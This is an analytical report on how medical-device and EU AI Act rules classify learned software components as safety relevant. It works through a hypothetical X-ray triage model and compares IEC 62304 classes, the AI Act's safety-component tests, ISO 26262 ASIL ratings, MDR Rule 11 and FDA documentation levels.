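# Can failure consequence analysis reliably classify learned components as safety relevant?

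## How medical software is classified by the harm its failure could cause

Failure consequence analysis is used to decide how carefully engineers must build a part of a system. The analyst assumes the part fails, works out the worst harm that could follow, and assigns a class based on that harm, with little or no regard to how likely the failure is. Makers of medical devices apply the method under IEC 62304, a standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2006 and amended in 2015. The standard has three software safety classes, ranging from A, which requires the least development work and documentation, through B to C, which requires the most.

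The standard dates from a time when almost all medical software consisted of rules written by programmers. Many devices now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. It matters whether the standard's method classifies these components correctly, because the class determines what the developer must do afterwards. Under-classification, giving a component a lower class than its possible harm warrants, lets a manufacturer build a dangerous part with less design work, less testing and fewer records for an auditor to examine.

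### Harm, hazard and hazardous situation

IEC 62304 takes its basic vocabulary from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk is the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it is.

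Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013) gives an example of how hazard, hazardous situation and harm are related for software that never touches a patient. Specialists from industry and a test institute wrote the document for manufacturers and for notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices for the European market. In the example, a program flips an image while processing an imported dataset. The flip is the hazard. The hazardous situation arises when the doctor mistakes one side of the body for the other, and the harm occurs when the doctor amputates the wrong leg.

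People disagree about which link in such a chain is the hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, describes a bug that makes a program display the wrong medication. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong drug are each a potential source of harm, so all three fit ISO's definition of a hazard. One solution is to use "hazard" only for the last link before the hazardous situation, which here would be the wrong drug.

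For most medical software, the hazard is information. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), counts delayed, inappropriate and erroneous information as hazards. The regulators want analysts to consider indirect as well as direct harm.

In a hypothetical hospital, a radiologist reads chest X-rays in order of arrival. A manufacturer trains a model on past X-rays to score each new image for urgency, and its software moves the images with the highest scores to the top of the radiologist's list. The model writes no report and removes nothing from the list, and the radiologist still reads every image. If the model gives a low score to an image that shows a collapsed lung, the hazard is late information. The hazardous situation is a patient with a collapsed lung whose X-ray sits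 unread while the staff assume that the urgent ones are already at the top. The harm is any worsening of the patient's condition during the wait, up to death.

### From failure to class A, B or C

Medical software is class C by default, and the manufacturer must justify any lower class. LDRA's *Ease the Heartache of Medical Device Software Certification*, a briefing from a vendor of software testing tools, reproduces the decision tree that the 2015 amendment introduced. The manufacturer first asks whether a software failure can lead to a hazardous situation. If it can't, the software is class A. If it can, the manufacturer evaluates the external risk controls, meaning safeguards outside the software, and asks whether a failure would still result in unacceptable risk. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software is also class A. If it is unacceptable, the software is class B when the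 possible injury is not serious and class C when it is serious or fatal.

Serious injury means injury or illness that threatens life, that permanently impairs a body function or permanently damages a body structure, or that needs medical or surgical intervention to prevent such impairment or damage. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) removed the words "directly or indirectly" from this definition. The amended definition does not exclude indirect injury, the only kind a badly sorted list can cause.

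The table sets the three conditions beside the main documents that each class requires.

| Class | Condition, once external risk controls count | What the developer must document |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation can arise, or the remaining risk is acceptable | Software requirements, system tests and release |
| B | The remaining risk is unacceptable, but the possible injury is not serious | All of the above, plus the architecture, verification of the units and their integration, and risk controls for each potential cause of a hazardous situation |
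| C | The remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible injury is serious or fatal | All of the above, plus a detailed design for each software unit |

Critics object to the wording of the conditions for classes B and C because products with unacceptable risks are generally not allowed on the market. The Johner Institute considers many arguments over the line between B and C to be of little use, because professional developers produce a detailed design and test their units anyway, and it advises manufacturers to work to class C throughout. The line between A and B matters more, because a manufacturer of class A software does not have to show an auditor an architecture or any verification other than the system test. No class sets requirements for training data. According to BSI's *Medical device software*, the draft second edition covers machine learning but leaves data quality to other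 standards. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the edition might not be published until 2029.

A software safety class is also different from the device's regulatory class, which determines how the device reaches the market. Team-NB point out that neither the European rules nor the standard maps one class onto the other.

A software system's class is most open to argument when it depends on external risk controls. The Johner Institute gives examples such as a mechanical shape that prevents an actuator from trapping a finger, and a motor that cannot exceed a certain speed whatever the software commands. A second, independent software system on its own hardware can also qualify if it checks the first system's results and intervenes, as can a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. The manufacturer has to verify that each control exists and works, usually through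 usability tests if the control is a person. A monitor inside the same software system may well reduce the risk, but it cannot lower the class.

The 2006 rule was much stricter. It classified software by severity alone, and only a hardware safeguard could lower the class, by one step. Team-NB explained that training, a doctor's review of the output, and a separate protective system that itself contained software could not lower it. Under that rule, once someone conceded that a delay could kill, the X-ray list would have been class C, and only hardware could have lowered it to B. Since 2015, the same product can drop from C to A in one step based on what people do, and how well they do it is an empirical question.

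The move depends on what counts as "acceptable" risk. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The manufacturer therefore first sets the threshold that separates class A from class C, though an auditor may challenge the criteria. Two careful companies with the same product and the same data could set the threshold differently.

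### Parts, wholes and segregation

IEC 62304 permits different classes for different software items, because a manufacturer rarely wants to build a whole system to the standard its most dangerous part requires. The IEC amendment defines an item as any identifiable part of a computer program, including source code, object code and control data. A file of trained model weights seems to qualify.

Each software item inherits the class of the larger item that contains it, unless the manufacturer documents why the smaller item cannot contribute to hazards of the same severity. The whole system has the highest class of any item in it. LDRA describe an example from the standard in which the manufacturer divides a class C system into item X, which has limited safety implications, and item Y, which does the critical work. The manufacturer can then divide Y in the same way, and so on down to units that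 are not divided further.

Each division needs segregation, meaning enough separation that one item's failure cannot affect the other. Team-NB distinguishes three levels. Functional segregation can use a "wrapper", a layer of code that blocks features the system should not use. Logical segregation can mean separate areas of memory, and physical segregation can mean separate processors. To prove that the separation works, the manufacturer first designs it in, then analyses it and finally tests it. The analysis might use a fault tree, which traces an accident back to its possible causes. The test might limit shared resources and check whether the class C units still function.

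All of this evidence concerns unintended influence, such as corrupted data, lost processor time or overwritten memory. The maker of the X-ray list could put the model on a separate server and show convincingly that a crash there never freezes the image viewer. But this separation would not protect a patient whose collapsed lung the model wrongly gave a low score, because the list is supposed to use the score.

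### Why the analyst treats failure as certain

The manufacturer does not estimate how often the software will fail at any point in the decision tree. In the 2006 text, the committee explained that there was no agreement on how to determine the probability of software failures by traditional statistical methods, and told manufacturers to assume it was 100%. The amended standard keeps this assumption, now written as a probability of 1, but applies it only to the safety classification. IMDRF, the international regulators' forum, found in January 2025 that there was still no broad consensus on a quantitative method, and suggested setting the probability of software failure to 1 and estimating the other factors where possible.

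The assumed 100% probability of software failure is a convention, not a measured rate. The Johner Institute points out that a single test producing the right output refutes the idea that the software always fails. It estimates that newly developed, thoroughly tested software should fail in no more than one in a hundred uses. Georg Heidenreich, a German standards expert quoted by the institute, followed the committee's discussions and confirms that the 100% was used only for classification, not for judging whether a risk was acceptable.

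It makes sense to keep failure rates out of the classification because the class determines how much work goes into making failures rare. A manufacturer who argued for class A because its software would rarely fail would be relying on the result of work that class A does not require.

A certain failure does not imply certain harm. Risk analysts split the probability of harm into two factors:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

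P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the hazardous situation leads to harm. Software failure is only one factor in P1. Christian Kaestner, a member of the project team for IEC 62304, gives an example on the training site Medical Device HQ. Software recommends one of five drugs, and 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. Suppose the software is certain to fail. If it fails by always choosing drug A, P1 is 100%. If it fails by choosing at random, P1 is 20%. Assuming that every allergic patient who takes drug A is harmed, P2 is 1%, so the probability of harm is 1% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. Kaestner allows that an analyst could assume the software always chooses drug A, to be safe.

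Other people can lower P1 further. In the Johner Institute's medication example, the program shows the wrong drug practically every time, but somebody may notice before the patient takes it, or the patient may take it and tolerate it.

As with the five drugs, P1 for the X-ray list depends on how the software fails. Suppose 40 images are waiting and the radiologist needs six minutes for each. If the failure shuffles the list at random, an image of a collapsed lung has on average 19.5 others ahead of it and waits just under two hours, about the same as the average wait in order of arrival. If the failure always puts that kind of image last, the wait is nearly four hours, and it has no upper limit if new images keep being placed ahead. The software fails with probability 1 in both cases, but P1 is far higher in the second. P2 depends on the illness, because a four-hour wait may be fatal with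 a collapsed lung and make no difference with a slow-growing tumour.

Probability has therefore affected the classification since 2015, through the question about acceptable risk. This includes the probability of what happens after the failure, such as a safeguard catching it, but not the probability of the failure itself.

### One list, class A and class C

An analyst who describes the product as software that only sorts a list will quickly classify it as class A. On this description, a failure only puts the list in the wrong order. The radiologist still reads every image, so no diagnosis changes. Before the product existed, images appeared in order of arrival, and nobody considered that a hazardous situation. The analyst therefore answers no to the first question in the decision tree. The manufacturer documents requirements, system tests and release, but has no safeguards to verify because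 the classification did not rely on any.

A second analyst starts with the patient and describes the same product as software that can delay urgent care. IMDRF suggests asking whether an erroneous output at that point in the workflow puts the patient on a path toward later harm. It can, so the analyst considers external risk controls. The radiologist's own reading is a weak control, because the hazard is the delay and the radiologist finds the collapsed lung only on reaching the image. An emergency doctor who suspects a collapsed lung may telephone, and a timer in a separate hospital system might bring forward any image that has gone unread for an hour. If the manufacturer can show that such measures leave an acceptable risk, the software is still class A, but now because of safeguards that somebody has to test. If not, the possible harm is death and the software is class C. Class B is not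 an option, because an analyst who accepts the delay as a hazard cannot show that the injury would be minor.

The second analysis is better. The comparison with order of arrival holds if the failure shuffles the list, but not if the model ranks one kind of image last every day, because staff who trust the ranking have less reason to look further down. However, the decision tree does not require the first analyst to consider that failure.

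The first analyst's instinct is understandable. IMDRF considers similar software that searches health records for signs of prediabetes and presents the likely cases to clinicians for review. It acknowledges that some patients could be worse off because the software misses them, but rates the risk as fairly low because the condition is at an early stage, the review is not urgent, and routine care offers other chances to spot the symptoms. These reasons depend on the disease and the clinical setting, and hardly any of them applies to a collapsed lung.

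### What the method takes for granted

The procedure gives the right class only if five premises are true, and IEC 62304 does not state them as conditions.

1. Failures can be described in advance. An analyst can say whether a failure leads to a hazardous situation only after saying what the failure is. "The list is in the wrong order" and "images of one kind always come last" are both descriptions of the X-ray list failing, and they lead to different classes.

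2. The worst harm can be bounded from the intended use, which is the use that the manufacturer sets out in its specifications and instructions. For the X-ray list the bound assumes that radiologists go on reading to the bottom. A hospital that sends the evening shift home once the top of the list is clear has a different worst case.

3. Parts can be judged separately. The manufacturer may give the model one class and the viewer another, provided that segregation covers every way in which the failure of one could matter to the other.

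4. Outside safeguards hold when the part fails. The emergency doctor's telephone call lowers the risk only if the doctor still makes it in a hospital where everyone believes that the software has already found the urgent cases.

5. Competent analysts reach the same class, and it stays right. Two readings of the X-ray list have already produced an A and a C. As for staying right, Team-NB warn that a manufacturer may have to update the risk analysis and reclassify the software during its life, which presupposes that somebody notices when the hospital, the patients or the model has changed.

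## How standards and EU law define safety relevance, and how they have been criticised

One of the two analysts who disagreed about the X-ray list asked what the software is for, and the other asked what happens to a patient when it goes wrong. Laws and standards use both questions. Under a purpose test, a part is safety relevant if its purpose is to protect people, as a smoke detector's is. Under a failure test, a part is safety relevant if its failure could hurt people, whatever its purpose. A car's throttle controller meets only the failure test, because its purpose is to make the car move, but a driver is in danger if it fails and the car will not stop accelerating.

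IEC 62304 relies on the failure test. Other schemes combine the two tests or grade the failure test differently, and a manufacturer may have to apply several schemes to the same product.

### Purpose and failure in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, places its heaviest product duties on high-risk AI systems. Their providers have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. One route to high-risk status, in Article 6(1), has two conditions. The AI system has to be a safety component of a product, or a product itself, covered by one of the older product laws the Act lists, such as those on toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices and vehicles. That law also has to require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before sale.

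Article 3(14) uses both tests, so a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The original Act did not explain what a safety function was. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026 to specify that a component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Lawmakers explained in a recital that providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems qualified, and that it risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified.

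The purpose test gives the provider considerable control, because the provider decides the intended purpose and states it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the provider's control as high under the purpose test and lower under the failure test, where the main evidence is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. But the law firm Freshfields, commenting on the draft in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), warns that a stated purpose will not protect a provider if the system does something else in practice.

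The amendment also added paragraphs 1a and 1b to Article 6. Under paragraph 1a, an AI system is not a safety component if people use it solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b overrides this exemption for any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer must therefore analyse what happens when the system fails before relying on paragraph 1a. If the analysis finds no such danger, the exemption adds little, because the system would not have met the definition anyway.

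The wording leaves a small gap because Article 3(14) covers danger to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. Suppose an AI system optimises pressure equipment at an unstaffed site, and its failure could wreck the equipment but injure nobody. The system meets the definition in Article 3(14), but paragraph 1a appears to exempt it, and paragraph 1b does not undo the exemption. A court could close the gap by holding that a function capable of destroying property does not count as "non-safety related".

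### The efficiency optimiser in a gas appliance

One example in the Commission's draft, an AI system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance, clearly shows how the two tests differ. In a typical boiler, surplus air carries heat up the flue, so reducing the air supply saves fuel. If the supply falls too far, the gas burns incompletely and produces carbon monoxide. An optimiser that is good at saving fuel may therefore operate close to the point where the appliance becomes dangerous.

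The European Commission considers the optimiser a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. Paragraph 1b leads to the same result, although paragraph 1a alone would seem to exempt the optimiser because its purpose is efficiency and it has no safety function. Because EU law requires an outside assessment of gas appliances, the optimiser would also be high-risk. An AI system that only plans heating times around a household's habits is not a safety component, according to the draft, because its failure would leave residents uncomfortable or raise their gas bills.

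The law firm William Fry describes intent and consequence as parallel routes, and points out that the same reasoning covers AI systems that time lift doors, keep cars in their lanes or aim agricultural sprayers. A provider may describe these systems as a convenience or a saving, but a lift door can still injure a passenger.

The gas example includes a condition about the appliance's design, so if a separate sensor cuts off the gas whenever carbon monoxide appears, the manufacturer could argue that a failure of the optimiser no longer endangers anyone. The Commission does not say whether that argument would succeed. The rules of IEC 62304 allow the equivalent argument, provided the cut-off is outside the software and the manufacturer verifies it.

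The Commission is firmer about human reviewers than IEC 62304, under which a user who checks the values can bring software down from class C to class A. Freshfields reads the Commission's draft to mean that a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by having a person check the output, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Freshfields bases this on the guidance for the Act's other route to high-risk status, a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment.

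For learned components, the most useful part of the Commission's draft is its account of failure, which includes false negatives, false positives, late outputs and drift (a gradual change in performance). By this account, an X-ray model that gives a collapsed lung a low score has failed even if all its code works as the programmers intended. The draft is less helpful on causes. It mentions programming errors and external influences such as an unforeseen data format, but a learned component can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary input in the expected format.

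The Commission also considers how likely a failure is, whereas IEC 62304 excludes likelihood by setting the probability of software failure to 1. A failure has to be more than a theoretical possibility, and it has to endanger people or property in the product's actual context. The draft sets no probability threshold. A manufacturer with strong test results could argue that a dangerous failure is merely theoretical, and the failure test would then depend on the quality of the engineering that the classification is supposed to govern.

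The Commission treats a smart thermostat that learns a household's routine as outside the definition, because a failure causes only discomfort or financial loss. In a footnote, it adds that a thermostat might qualify, depending on its design and on foreseeable conditions of use, particularly where children and vulnerable people are concerned. If the same thermostat left a house unheated in January, most adults would be uncomfortable, but a frail adult would be in danger.

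### Draft guidance and postponed duties

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the amendment became law, and they still quote the old definition. The gas example also fits the new wording. According to the general chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (European Commission, 2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to consult the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, again and to hold another round of public feedback. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

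The amended definition has applied since 27 July 2026, but it has few practical effects yet. Article 6(1) and the high-risk duties for regulated products apply only from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The delay is partly due to a shortage of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

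Some product laws complicate the condition about third-party assessment by letting a manufacturer check its own product if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In the Commission's view, using this option does not avoid high-risk classification. William Fry consider this the most significant clarification in practice. Under the European Union's amendment, a manufacturer can still use the self-assessment option after a high-risk classification, as long as it also applies standards covering the AI Act's requirements.

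The amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act's product list where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The definition of a safety component still matters for machines, because the new requirements will cover only AI systems that Article 6(1) classifies as high-risk.

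Trade unionists fear that lawmakers could narrow the definition further. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift with an AI system that detects people and triggers an emergency brake. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind a stack of boxes, so the brake never engages. They warn that any further narrowing could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. The present wording does not remove it, because the system is meant to prevent collisions and so passes the purpose test even if a manufacturer argues that the driver could have braked.

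### How carmakers grade a failure

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses a failure test with more gradations. It assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, to each hazardous event that a malfunction could cause. The analyst rates the event's severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries or injuries that people may not survive. Exposure describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, up to E4 for situations that take up more than a tenth of average driving time. Controllability describes how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. At least 99% of drivers could avoid it at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3.

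Lane assistance, one of the Commission's examples, shows how a row of the table works. The analyst imagines that the function steers the car into oncoming traffic on a country road. A head-on collision can kill, so severity is S3. Drivers spend a large part of their time on roads with oncoming traffic, so exposure is E4. The row for S3 and E4 then gives three possible results:

| Severity and exposure | C1: simple to control | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
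|---|---|---|---|
| S3, E4 | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

The result depends on how hard the steering motor can turn the wheel. If almost any driver can overpower the motor, the analyst can defend C1 and the function gets ASIL B. A stronger motor, or a sudden movement that leaves no time to react, leads to ASIL D. The rest of the table follows from adding the three ratings, provided each is 1 or above. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM" (quality management), which means that the standard requires no special safety process.

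Exposure is the probability of the driving situation, not of the malfunction. Engineers leave out the failure rate for much the same reason as under IEC 62304.

An automatic emergency brake can meet the AI Act's purpose test, because it is meant to prevent collisions, and still rate low on the ASIL scale. For the ASIL, the analyst rates each kind of malfunction separately. If the brake fails to engage, an analyst might argue that most drivers would brake themselves (C1) and that emergencies are uncommon (E2). With S3 for severity, the total is 6, which gives QM. Another analyst might object that drivers who trust the system look away from the road and brake too late. A rating of C3 raises the total to 8, which gives ASIL B. Here, as in the example of the emergency doctor's telephone call about an unread X-ray, the safeguard is a person whose behaviour the product may change.

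### Medical device classes and US documentation levels

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has four main regulatory classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and manufacturers need a notified body for all software above class I. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions in class IIa by default. It moves up to IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. Most other software is in class I.

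Rule 11 concerns the decision that the software helps someone make, and an analyst who reads it literally could put nearly any software for emergencies in class III. In 2019 the Medical Device Coordination Group, where national regulators agree on common guidance, softened this with a table that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the influence of the information. In a critical condition, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, and software that steers what happens next, including triage, is in class IIb. The X-ray list would therefore be in class IIb if a collapsed lung counts as critical.

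The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides how much a manufacturer must submit about its software using two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced, described in guidance from 2023. A submission needs Enhanced documentation if a failure or flaw in the software could present a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer assesses this before considering any risk controls. Enhanced documentation includes the detailed design specification and the records of unit and integration tests, which a manufacturer at the Basic level keeps in its own files.

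The Johner Institute stresses the difference between submitting documents and creating them. The FDA's guidance on software validation does not vary with the documentation level, so a manufacturer at the Basic level submits less documentation to the agency but must still do the work. Under IEC 62304, by contrast, a manufacturer of class A software can leave out the architecture and most of the verification.

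### High on one scale and low on another

The table sets out what an analyst has to decide under each scheme, and whether safeguards can lower the result.

| Scheme | Question for the analyst | Do safeguards count? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 software safety class | What injury could a software failure cause? | Yes, if they are outside the software |
| AI Act safety component | Is the part meant to protect people or property, or would its failure endanger them? | Unsettled; the gas example depends on the appliance's design |
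| ASIL | How severe is the harm from a malfunction, how common is the situation, and how easily can people avoid the harm? | The driver's reaction counts, but the system's own safety mechanisms do not |
| EU medical device class, Rule 11 | How much harm could decisions based on the software's information cause? | No |
| FDA documentation level | Could a failure or flaw cause death or serious injury? | No |

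The X-ray list can rank low on one scale and high on others. If the manufacturer verifies enough safeguards in the hospital, the software is in class A under IEC 62304. Those safeguards don't affect its classification under Rule 11, so it remains in class IIb. They don't affect the FDA's documentation level either, so an analyst who accepts that a delay could kill would still prepare Enhanced documentation. From August 2028, the list will also be high-risk under the AI Act, whether or not it is a safety component, because the software is itself a medical device that needs a notified body.

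The opposite can happen with a powered wheelchair. European regulators place it in class I, and the software that drives it takes the same class. Yet a steering failure beside a busy road could kill the occupant, so the steering software is class C under IEC 62304 unless something outside the software prevents the accident. Suppose the manufacturer adds a learned component that detects kerbs and stops the chair. It would meet both of the AI Act's tests for a safety component. But it would not be high-risk unless another product law required an outside assessment, because a manufacturer can place a class I device of this kind on the market without a notified body.

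Both profiles are valid, because Rule 11 determines who must approve the product and the software safety class determines how the manufacturer must build the software. People go wrong when they use one result as evidence for another, for instance by assuming that a class I device can contain only class A software. Some disagreement between analysts may arise because they apply a definition from another scheme, though only studies of analysts at work can show how often this happens.

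### Objections to the IEC 62304 classes

Critics of IEC 62304 object that software is assigned to class B or C only if it leaves a risk that would generally keep a device off the market. The Johner Institute concludes from this that if a software failure really did result in unacceptable risk, only class A software could exist.

The rule makes sense if "unacceptable" means unacceptable without the work that classes B and C require. Manufacturers classify software early and count only the safeguards outside it. At that stage a ventilator's control software may well leave an unacceptable risk, which careful design, testing and internal checks later reduce to an acceptable level. The decision tree does not state that the risk is judged before this work, so analysts have to supply that condition themselves.

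The standards committee tried to fix the wording in an earlier draft of a second edition, which it withdrew around the turn of 2022. Under that draft, the manufacturer would have considered the external controls and then asked whether the hazardous situation *can* lead to unacceptable risk. The Johner Institute preferred this version but criticised the new wording because risk already includes probability, and "can" brings it in a second time.

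The institute also finds that manufacturers misread the rule that sets the probability of software failure to 1. They overlook the accompanying explanation, which limits the rule to classification, and use the figure when they evaluate the device's actual risk. If a program displays a wrong dose once in 10,000 uses and a nurse overlooks one wrong dose in ten, a patient receives a wrong dose once in 100,000 uses. A manufacturer who misreads the rule calculates one in ten. Testing cannot improve this figure, because it affects only the probability of software failure, which the manufacturer has fixed at 1. The misreading therefore hides the benefit of good engineering and pushes manufacturers towards safeguards outside the software, whether or not these work better.

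A more practical objection is that arguing over a class can take more time than a lower class saves. The Johner Institute adds that developers struggle to follow different specifications within one software system, which makes trouble in audits more likely, and that doing less work leaves more errors undetected. It also questions whether a class A file is enough for the EU market, since the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to describe the software's design and main components. Manufacturers might therefore have to document an architecture even for class A software.

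The institute sells training and advice on these standards, so it has an interest in manufacturers doing more than the minimum. Its point about cost is still persuasive for the choice between B and C, where the main difference is the requirement for a detailed design of each software unit. The institute considers even this requirement confused, because a unit is by definition a part that the manufacturer does not divide further, and a design normally explains how something divides into parts.

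The requirement fits learned components especially badly. The unit might be a file of millions of weights. A developer can describe the network's layers and the format of its inputs and outputs, but that description would not explain why the model gives one X-ray a high score and another a low one. Moving the X-ray model from class B to class C therefore adds a document but little knowledge of when the model goes wrong.

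### Two levels in place of three classes

The standards committee is again working on a second edition. According to *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), a summary by the testing and certification organisation NSF, the draft replaces the three classes with two levels of rigour in the development process. Level I replaces class A, and Level II replaces classes B and C. The draft also extends the standard from medical devices to health software in general, which would include products such as fitness apps.

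Two levels would end the argument over whether a part belongs in class B or C, at least formally. The committee's design specification for the new edition calls for methods that are "commensurate" with the product's intended use and risk. For design reviews, it gives a range from pair programming, in which two developers work together on the same code, to formal review methods. Manufacturers would therefore still have to choose how much rigour to apply to a part, guided by a general principle instead of a class.

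Germany's national committee for medical software wants a uniform way to make that choice and regards the software development plan as the natural place to record it. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee was discussing a document that would let manufacturers bring back classes B and C, to some extent, inside Level II, so that they could keep their existing processes and still comply with the new edition. The discussion suggests that some manufacturers find the distinction useful, or at least easier to keep than to replace.

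The reform would not settle the dispute over the X-ray list. The two analysts chose classes A and C, and under the draft they would presumably choose Level I and Level II. Because the draft removes the middle class, their disagreement would be about a single boundary, and a manufacturer in the lower level would have much less to document than one in the higher level.

Companies planning for the new edition have had unreliable dates to work with. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, a supplier's web page, gave 12 August 2026 as the publication date and May as the start of the final draft stage. MedDeviceGuide, another trade site, also expected the edition by August 2026. A later version of Critical Software's page moved the date to late 2026 or early 2027.

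The project's official record does not fit these dates. ISS's *IEC 62304 ED2*, the Serbian standards body's entry for the IEC project, places it at the committee draft stage, with a draft listed for May 2026. National committees still have to comment and vote several times after that stage. The Johner Institute reported that the working group had received just under 1,500 comments on the 2025 draft and was preparing a second committee draft. The institute expects the final draft in 2028 and publication in 2029, while the IEC forecasts publication in October 2028. Even these dates may be optimistic, since iTeh Standards' *Health software*, a catalogue entry for the European version of the previous draft, records a decision to drop that project.

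The new edition leaves data quality to other standards and will probably change little for learned components. IntuitionLabs, a software company that follows the revision, reports that the working draft of July 2026 puts its guidance on AI in an informative annex, which adds no mandatory requirements. If the committee keeps the guidance there, the maker of the X-ray list could follow every binding clause at Level II without showing that the training images included enough collapsed lungs.

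## Failures and harms that depend on the input

The first premise of failure consequence analysis is that an analyst can describe failures in advance. This is usually easy with handwritten software, because a failure is a departure from the specification. A dose calculator should multiply the patient's weight by a fixed amount of drug per kilogram, and it fails if it does anything else. The X-ray model has no such rule, because its developers gave it only past images labelled by urgency.

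### Faults, failures and functional insufficiencies

Safety engineers distinguish a failure from its cause. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper for the aviation, rail and car industries, says that a failure occurs when a system no longer performs its intended function. A fault is the presumed cause of a failure. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign in software that calculates doses, the wrong sign is the fault and the wrong dose on the screen is the failure.

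Machine learning researchers use "error" in another sense, to mean the gap between the function they wanted and the one they obtained. Delseny and colleagues list three sources of this gap: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the function exactly, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the training procedure may not find the best available result. Developers can narrow the gap, but there is no coding mistake, such as a wrong sign, to find and correct.

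A functional insufficiency is a limit in a function's design that causes harm in some conditions even though nothing has broken. The term comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). The limit may be in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign the developers never listed, or in performance, such as a sensor's range. It causes harm only when the vehicle meets a triggering condition. ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a motorway. The brake has a performance insufficiency, and the circumstances that make the sign look like a car are the triggering condition.

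In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki explain why learned components are prone to failures that depend on the input. A trained model nearly always has some error rate, so engineers must expect it to fail occasionally. The training set cannot contain every input, and it may under-represent dangerous cases because these are often rare. Engineers also cannot write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. They can state partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, but otherwise they have to rely on examples.

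The mistakes also differ in the inputs on which they occur, and *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three types. Generalisation errors occur on new inputs that resemble the training data, distributional errors on inputs from a different source, and adversarial errors on inputs that somebody has altered to cause a mistake. If nearly all the training X-rays came from fixed scanners, a hospital that also uses portable ones should expect distributional errors.

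*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the difficulty blamed on machine learning comes from the open environment in which an automated car has to drive, and would remain if programmers wrote every rule by hand. A handwritten rule for the distance to the car in front can indeed be insufficient. But a learned component's failures are harder to describe in advance. An engineer can read the handwritten rule and work out which situations it will mishandle, while the inner workings of a large model are, as the paper accepts, effectively a black box.

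### How the car industry extended its standards

ISO 26262, the standard that defines the ASIL ratings, covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. Its users assume that the specification is safe and look for departures from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes how BMW assured its first car that lets the driver look away, illustrates this with potholes. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down on a bad road surface, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned, so the analysis produces no safety requirement.

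In their second example, the specification requires the car to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate that person to within one metre. No perception system achieves this with certainty, so engineers who test for long enough will always find a violation. Under ISO 26262 they are supposed to resolve every error they find, so they would never finish.

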